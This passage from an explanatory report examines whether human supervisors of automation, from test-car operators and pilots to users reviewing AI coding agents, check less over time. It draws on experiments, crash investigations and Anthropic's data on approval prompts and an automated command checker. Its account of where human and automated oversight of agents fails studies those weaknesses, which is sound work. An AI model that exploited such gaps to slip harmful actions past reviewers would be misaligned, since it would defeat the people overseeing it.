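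Specialists show the effect in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. A session like that also tells the radiologists that somebody is testing them, which may account for some of the improvement. (Airport security services use a related trick, adding images of fictional threats to real luggage scans.)

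These experiments are suggestive evidence at best about how people review an AI agent's work. Looking for a tool in a picture takes a second or two, and the searcher knows what a tool looks like, whereas a reviewer may not know what a wrong line in a contract or a program would look like. People who rarely find such errors probably also stop reading sooner, but these experiments did not test that.

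### Losing the skill to check

People who stop doing a job may also become worse at judging it. The study that has attracted the most attention looked at colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspected growths on the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

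That recorded rate of 28.4% depends on how many patients had an adenoma as well as how often doctors found one. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would fall without any doctor getting worse. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but they didn't randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" periods or include a comparison group of doctors who never got the software.

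The doctors were also much busier in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with the software. In the examinations where they used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still a lower share than they had found without it a few months before. If the software helps, as trials of similar tools have generally found, this result is strange and suggests a change in the patients or the workload.

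Three months is also quick for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and searched less actively on days without it. That would be a change in habit and might reverse within weeks. To tell a lost skill from a changed habit, researchers would have to remove the software permanently and keep measuring how well the doctors find growths. The study is a good reason to run that test, but it is weak evidence that AI has already made these doctors less skilled.

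### When is less checking a mistake?

All of this assumes that the people who missed failures were doing something wrong, but Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that hardly anyone had shown this.

A person monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time. Her best strategy is to check each one according to how quickly it can go wrong and how serious a missed failure would be, so she should check a reliable instrument rarely. If it fails while she is checking another, she will miss the failure even though she did nothing wrong. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't show complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and find that the person looked less often. Looking more often than the ideal observer is also a mistake, because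 it means she was too sceptical and wasted effort.

The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard. The researchers counted key presses but did not record where people looked. They told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel while still supervising the software, and did not explain the consequences of missing a fault. Someone who neglected the gauges might therefore have been following instructions.

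A little algebra shows how much depends on that missing price. Suppose one glance takes in all four gauges and a person glances every *T* seconds. A fault lasts 10 seconds, so she catches every fault if *T* is 10 or less, and a share 10/*T* of them if it is longer. Let a glance cost *k*, let a missed fault cost *M*, and let the software leave *f* faults a second for her to catch. For any *T* above 10, her cost per second is

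*k*/*T* + *f* × *M* × (1 − 10/*T*) = *f* × *M* + (*k* − 10 × *f* × *M*)/*T*.

If 10 × *f* × *M* is greater than *k*, the more often she glances the better, up to once every 10 seconds. If it is smaller, she should never look. The 87.5% software left her 2 faults to catch in 600 seconds, so looking is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than 30 times as bad as a glance. The 56.25% software left her 7, so looking is worthwhile if a missed fault is more than about 9 times as bad. The ideal observer therefore watches the good and the bad software equally closely if missed faults are serious enough, and ignores both if they are trivial. Catching a third of the faults, which would take a glance every 30 seconds, is never the best plan in this model. It could be in real life, because a glance does more harm when the joystick target is wandering off.

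*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this type, and finds that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. If growing trust had caused this, their monitoring should have become less efficient over time, but it became more efficient.

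Parasuraman's side can reasonably reply that people whose software varied in reliability had the same instructions and caught more than twice as many faults, and their joystick and fuel scores were no worse. If they could watch the gauges more closely with so little effect on their other tasks, the other group could have done so too. This argument doesn't require comparison with an ideal observer, but it relies on finding no difference in the other tasks, and a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small experiment.

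Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured checking directly. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers compared the readings each participant opened with those needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis, and found that participants opened too few. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had been checking least, although some poor checkers did not follow it.

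Even this test is not quite the one Moray and Inagaki asked for. Its standard was checking everything needed to be sure, and an ideal observer with other work to do might check less. But that standard seems right for a reviewer whose job is to confirm each output. A reviewer who signs off a diagnosis without opening the readings has not confirmed it, even if saving the time was sensible.

The same experiment tested a remedy by letting some participants see the aid fail during training. They later checked significantly more, though still not always enough. The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some people experience missed alarms in training and only told others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced the misses became more careful about alarms, but they accepted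 the aid's diagnoses as readily as everyone else. They seem to have learned that the system can miss alarms, but not that it can be wrong in general. Similarly, a reviewer who once caught an AI agent inventing a figure might check its figures but keep trusting its quotations.

Bad experiences with an automated aid had stronger effects than good ones in *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The study varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Because one failure can undo the effect of many successes, failures should slow the loop between growing trust and reduced checking, but only if somebody notices them.

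## What has happened when pilots and drivers supervised automation?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it went wrong, but she had been looking down at her phone. A camera had filmed the employee for the whole trip, so investigators could measure when she was looking away from the road, whereas the cockpit experiments had to infer inattention from missed key presses.

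### The test car in Tempe

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, the car could have avoided the collision only by braking harder than Uber allowed the software to brake, and the design left such cases to the operator.

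The car was moving on public roads for 31½ minutes before the crash, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

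The NTSB called this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is plausible, but the footage doesn't prove it. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so nothing the software did that evening could have led her to start watching. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she may have learned from those trips that she could safely look away. But the report includes no measurements of her glances on those trips, and some people might watch television from their first week in a dull job.

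Uber had also reduced the checking. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road, while the other, in the passenger seat, noted anything odd on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made the note-taking simpler. The company told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

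Supervisors could watch footage from the camera in each car, but Uber said that they spot-checked it infrequently, usually after a report that somebody had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. A rate of violations can't be calculated from these cases because Uber recorded only the checks that found something.

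These two cutbacks probably made each other worse. Uber encouraged operators to report their colleagues, and a colleague in the passenger seat is the person most likely to see an operator using a phone. Once operators rode alone, supervisors would have received fewer reports and had fewer reasons to review the footage. The operator in the crash had a clean disciplinary record and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of her.

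The record of the software's errors also depended on the operator's attention. Operators had to tag any unusual behaviour by the car, and an operator who is watching a show will tag less of it. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. The software had presumably misjudged some of them before, without consequences and perhaps without anyone noticing.

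Uber said it cut back because of the new tablet and because it wanted to run more cars. A company can weaken its checks for those reasons whether or not it trusts the machine, so the case doesn't show that a good record led Uber to cut back. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the person in the driver's seat, and sends a report to a supervisor, when that person looks away for several seconds.

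### Four weeks with a driving assistant

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars fitted with cameras to see how ordinary drivers behave. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. Its cruise control kept the car at a distance from the vehicle ahead, and its Pilot Assist system also steered to keep the car in its lane. The driver still had to watch the road at all times.

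At first, the volunteers were about as attentive with the automation as without it, according to the IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be handling electronics or to have both hands off the wheel as they had been at the start.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed that group and added two more, for a total of 29 drivers. Counting only driving on motorways and similar roads, they measured what share of the time drivers were occupied by distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as phones, the car's controls, food and grooming.

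| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The results for groups A and B fit the idea that people relax as they get used to a system. Both groups were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and less careful by the end. But these results rest on very little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's figure for the second fortnight comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use among ten people, of which roughly nine minutes were distracted. A few long meals could account for much of that. In group A, the rise in overall distraction with Pilot Assist was not statistically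 significant.

Group C used the system far more and was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Some drivers may become complacent immediately, or the change may have happened within the first fortnight, when these drivers spent 18 hours with Pilot Assist. The analysis treats that fortnight as one block, so it would not show a change within it.

The groups also differed in other ways, so they are hard to compare. Volvo's dealers updated the software between groups, and the researchers changed how they recruited and trained people. Group C's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training focused more on its limits. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have done so when the road was easy and they wanted to eat. Reagan and colleagues (2024) leave open whether distraction made the drivers less safe, which can't be determined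 from this study because the automation was also helping them.

In another month-long study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. This study focused on how often they triggered the car's attention warnings, according to the IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Some drivers multitask while still satisfying the system's requirements. IIHS president David Harkey compared this to training. If drivers learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do just that, he said in remarks the Colorado Department of Transportation reposted under the same title. A car that measures attention this way could log fewer and fewer lapses while its driver pays no more attention to the road.

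### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can miss a failure to supervise the car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Two of the experiments ended with an obstacle the car would not avoid, and 21 of the 76 drivers in those two hit it while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe those two experiments in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver controlled it from the back seat. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for half an hour without trouble. Then the car in front swerved aside, revealing either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car about 60 metres and 3 seconds ahead. The object had also been visible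 for a few seconds from the top of a rise. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

The researchers had told the drivers to intervene whenever necessary and warned them that the automation could fail to deal with objects in the lane. The car displayed a reminder whenever a driver looked away too long. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

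Making drivers hold the wheel didn't help. Of the 30 who had to, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not. Drivers' expectations mattered more. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had thought the car would act. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did.

The researchers asked drivers about trust only after the obstacle had appeared. Someone who had just hit an inflatable car without reacting might explain it by saying that he had trusted the automation, while someone who had swerved might remember having doubts. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association rather than proof that trust causes crashes. The experiments also had no group that drove without automation, so they don't show how many people would have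 hit the object anyway. And people may be less afraid of hitting an inflatable car on a closed track than a truck on a motorway.

The result still matters for anyone who measures checking by where people look. In terms of the invoice example, the checking rate at the critical moment was close to 100%, and the detection probability was also high if detection means seeing the object. The failure came at the next step, when the driver had to decide that she, not the car, needed to respond to the object. Similarly, a reviewer can read a wrong line in an AI agent's work and assume the agent had a reason for it.

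Attention earlier in the drive may also have mattered, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Reminders could get them to look at the road again, but perhaps did not restore their sense of being in charge.

### What regulators concluded

The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of two crashes before Tempe that involved drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and at Culver City, California, in 2018. After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged, and most replied with plans. Autopilot measured engagement by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, a method the NTSB considered ineffective.

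The NTSB can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can press a manufacturer to recall its cars, took longer to act. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot's steering feature. NHTSA had concluded that the feature's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed but sent out a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

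When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. This count doesn't measure the risk of using Autopilot, because it leaves out journeys on which the driver or the car avoided a crash.

The same investigation found a gap in Tesla's own crash records. Tesla mostly received data about crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record, so Tesla could miss many less severe ones. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

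### Pilots with time to think

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than drivers, and with far more training. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator using two levels of automation, and a researcher periodically asked what they were thinking about.

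With more automation, the share of thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while the share about the broader flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%. So the pilots mostly used the freed attention as the designers had hoped. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 21% of the total when all was going to plan, compared with 7% when the pilots were performing badly.

This is milder than the usual account of complacency, because on these figures the higher level of automation did not itself make pilots' minds wander more. But their minds wandered most when everything seemed to be going to plan, which is also when a silent fault begins. The study took place in a simulator and relied on pilots reporting their own thoughts, so it may understate how often their minds wander on a long night flight.

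In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was descending to land at Amsterdam when one of its radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, gave a false reading of minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down and reduced the engines to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted to the falling speed until the stall warning, at about 460 feet. The aircraft crashed short of the runway and nine people died. Trust in the throttle was at most one of several causes, because the crew were busy with late landing checks and idle power was normal for part of the descent.

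According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report on the accident, the aircraft's flight recorder held data from eight flights, and the same fault had occurred before two earlier landings, both safe. The board found that crews often did not report such faults and warned that airlines and manufacturers could therefore misjudge the risk. A fault that did no harm had counted as a good result, as with the brief GPS dropout on the Royal Majesty.

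### Records that do not depend on the crew

Airlines had already begun to address this problem with data that crews don't have to volunteer. In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads recordings from its ordinary flights, and software searches them for times when the aircraft went outside set limits, such as by flying too fast near the ground or descending too steeply. An analyst then decides whether each event was real. Many airlines let only a trusted intermediary, often a pilot, learn who was flying, so that crews don't fear the programme. International standards have required such programmes for larger airliners since 2005.

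This gives the airline a count of events out of a known number of flights. Uber had no comparable count because, although it also recorded its operators, supervisors opened the recordings mainly after a complaint. An airline that searches all its flights also finds events that the crew missed, forgot or chose not to report.

Unstable approaches are a good example. An approach is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast or too high at a point where it should be settled for landing. Airlines generally require the crew to break off the approach and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, found that crews landed anyway in about 97% of cases. Nearly all of these landings end safely, so crews have little reason to report them. An airline that relied on reports would therefore conclude that its pilots follow the rule.

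Recordings also miss things, because the software detects only what someone has programmed it to find and depends on the aircraft's sensors. For example, a recorder stores the aircraft's speed but not whether anyone was monitoring it.

Line operations safety audits fill part of that gap by putting a trained observer in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. The observer notes what went wrong, who noticed and what they did about it. The crew can refuse to take part, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. If an airline chose the flights by lottery, the method would come close to a random audit.

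*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises the results from several thousand flights. Observers saw at least one crew error on about 80% of the flights. Most errors had no consequences, but crews either did not detect or did not respond to about 45% of them. This figure includes errors that pilots saw and let pass, so it doesn't directly measure detection. An airline that relied on its crews' reports could hardly have learned about the errors they never saw.

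The observers' counts are probably too low as well. Pilots are likely to be more careful than usual when a stranger is sitting behind them, and the observer will miss some errors.

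## Do people supervising AI agents check less over time?

An AI agent that writes software can also run commands on its user's computer, where a wrong command can delete files or expose a password. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, therefore showed all users an approval prompt before each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic could count how many users changed them across millions of sessions, which gave it far more data than any cockpit experiment produced. However, the data mostly records clicks, which don't show what people noticed.

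### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer users of Claude Code with more experienced ones. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

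Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the extra interruptions show that people are still watching, and they may be watching more effectively because they no longer review routine requests. Some internal figures fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude, the model that runs the agent, judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that neither Claude nor the staff noticed would have counted as a success.

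More worryingly, users may have given up one check and put little in its place. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems, partly because people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

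Turns may also get longer as users gain experience, so each turn has more actions to interrupt. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one instruction from a novice sets off about 5 actions by the agent, and one from an expert about 12. If new and experienced users differed by that much, 100 turns by new users would contain 500 actions and 5 interruptions, or 1 per 100 actions. The same number of turns by experienced users would contain 1,200 actions and 9 interruptions, or 0.75 per 100 actions. Interruptions per turn would nearly double, but interruptions per action would fall by a quarter. This calculation is only an illustration, because "expert" in that paper means someone who knows the subject of the task, not a long-time Claude Code user.

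The February study also did not follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. Its charts cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have switched off the approval prompts in their first week. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step.

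Choosing between the two readings requires knowing which turns went wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns contain a harmful mistake, and experienced users interrupt 90 turns. They are supervising well if 80 of those interruptions stop a mistake and badly if only 10 do, but the interruption rate is 9% in both cases. Anthropic could closely examine a random sample of turns and compare the share of mistakes that users stopped early on with the share the same users stopped months later. The count should include refused prompts as well as interruptions, and record whether the user acted before or after the damage.

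Survey answers give some support to the view that people who give agents more autonomy also check them less. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents and how closely they reviewed the actions they approved. Each of the study's 77 comparisons paired autonomy in one kind of work with how closely developers reviewed one kind of action. In 48 of them, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. The other 29 showed no clear link. Developers who granted more autonomy did not use more safeguards either. However, the comparisons left out interruptions, which Anthropic thinks compensate for less review.

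Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. The share who often approved actions this way was 70% among developers aware of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who weren't, and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These figures come from developers' own accounts, given once, so they can't show whether anyone's habits changed.

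### One dangerous command

Anthropic has also tested what approval prompts catch, and published the results in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It announced there that an automated checker would replace most approval prompts for many subscribers. The checker examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

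A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated checker. The published totals are enough to fill in this table:

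| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the software checker caught 89%. A person reviewing the commands the checker let through would have added very little, since testers refused only 6 of those 116 (5%). They refused 15% of the ones it blocked, so people and software tended to miss the same commands.

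An approval prompt shows the user every action, so the nominal checking rate was 100%. The 13.6% figure combines both testers who didn't read the prompt and those who read it and saw nothing wrong.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They may have learned to expect no problems, or they may have been tired. The same two explanations apply to Molloy and Parasuraman's half-hour sessions. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline also happened within a session, so a developer who returns the next morning might refuse about 17% again.

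The testers weren't risking their own files, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer working on her own project. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Each tester saw one planted command, which is enough to calculate an average over a thousand people but too little to judge any one of them.

The comparison with the checker deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic was evaluating its own product in an article that promotes it. The article does not report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in this experiment, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also reports less unintended harm with the checker in real sessions, but it did not assign those sessions at random. The low score for people is easier to believe than the exact size of the gap, because it agrees with the findings of other experiments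 on rare events in a stream of routine ones.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a pattern security researchers call approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably safe.

The approval rate can't settle which it is. Suppose a share *b* of requests deserve refusal, and a user refuses a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Her refusal rate is then

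*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

Three very different situations give the 3% that Anthropic observed:

| | Requests that deserve refusal | Share of those she refuses | Share of harmless requests she refuses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good agent, perfect reviewer | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Terrible agent, careless reviewer | 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Very good agent, reviewer who sees no danger but often changes her mind | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

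If users caught 13.6% of bad requests, as in the experiment, and refused nothing else, 22% of all requests would have to be bad to account for the refusals, which is hard to believe of a product people use every day. Either users catch more bad requests in their own projects than the testers did, or most refusals are for reasons other than danger.

Users are much more likely to say no when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task before starting. They reject 39% of those plans, so they don't approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they had something else in mind and want another. The 39% therefore shows that users read the plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones.

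Even reading a permission prompt may not help much. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script, which the prompt does not show. The user then has almost no chance of spotting a problem, however carefully they read the prompt. But when an agent edits a file, the user can usually compare the old and new versions line by line. Wu and colleagues report that developers in the survey who made such comparisons less often approved several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and requests to read passwords.

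Many users avoid the prompts by writing a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python code to run, for instance, in practice allows anything to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

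This is the most direct evidence that checking falls as people use an agent, because a rule of this kind sets the checking rate for approvals to zero and keeps it there. However, the growth figure counts everyone who has ever written a rule, so it may still include people who later regretted doing so.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also looked at 290 incident reports and found that the way users reviewed agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt they saw contained too little information (some cases had both problems). Like the count of Autopilot crashes, these numbers leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

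It isn't clear that trust has much to do with why people check less over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Even someone who distrusts an agent could stop reading its prompts after dozens of them. If so, people check less because there are too many prompts, regardless of the agent's record, and the obvious remedy is to ask less often. One way is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and let it act freely there. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

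### The same reviewers over seven months

The closest thing to a long field study concerns a later checkpoint, the review of finished code. When a coding agent finishes a change to a shared project, it submits a pull request, and a person decides whether to accept the change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public projects, between January and July 2025.

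Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The change is clearer between the first and last tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Not everyone moved in the same direction. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

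Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have started approving by habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers comment mostly when they find a problem, so the number of comments, like a recorded error rate, depends on how many problems there are as well as how carefully people check. If the code improved, a reviewer who was as careful as before would still approve more and comment less.

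The study did not measure code quality, a limitation stressed in the paper, and the agents' makers released updates during those months. The pull requests did not get smaller, which is weak evidence against the idea that the work became easier to approve. Approval also seemed to follow the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date, but the two rise together for any one person and are hard to separate. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything, but it doesn't show whether the agents had improved or the reviewers had merely come to believe they had.

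A follow-up makes habit look less likely. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the comments from the same reviews. Comments in the last tenth of reviews were on average as long as those in the first tenth (about 17½ words), and about as likely to contain a suggestion, a question or a piece of code. Vocabulary and references to specific parts of the program also held steady. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were no vaguer. People who were skimming would probably have written vaguer comments, unless they commented only on obvious errors.

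Review of agents' code became more permissive over seven months, but nobody yet knows whether it became worse. An expert could find out by counting the defects in random samples of early and late approvals. Those agents are now more than a year out of date, so the answer might not hold for current ones.

### Checks that could not find the error

Most of these figures measure only whether people checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched how people checked an agent's work and found that many checked but still missed the error.

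The 36 participants each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had an error that failed the automatic tests on another, and had a silent error that passed the tests on the third. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and in 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

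In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often not the kind that would reveal the error. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake in the code. Across all the tasks, there were 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could expose the error. In 5 of them, they looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant. Manzey and colleagues had similarly observed people open a contradictory reading without taking it in.

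In the second round, participants recognised the error in 54% of tasks, up from 31% in the first, although the share of tasks with extra checking stayed at about 92%. Before the second round, they had seen how well their first three solutions had done, which is feedback that people normally don't get when errors are silent. That may explain the improvement, but so may practice, or the suspicion that the tasks contained traps, which one participant mentioned.

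The experiment offers little evidence that long experience with agents makes people careless. Participants who often handed multi-step work to AI did no better or worse than the others, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, however, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

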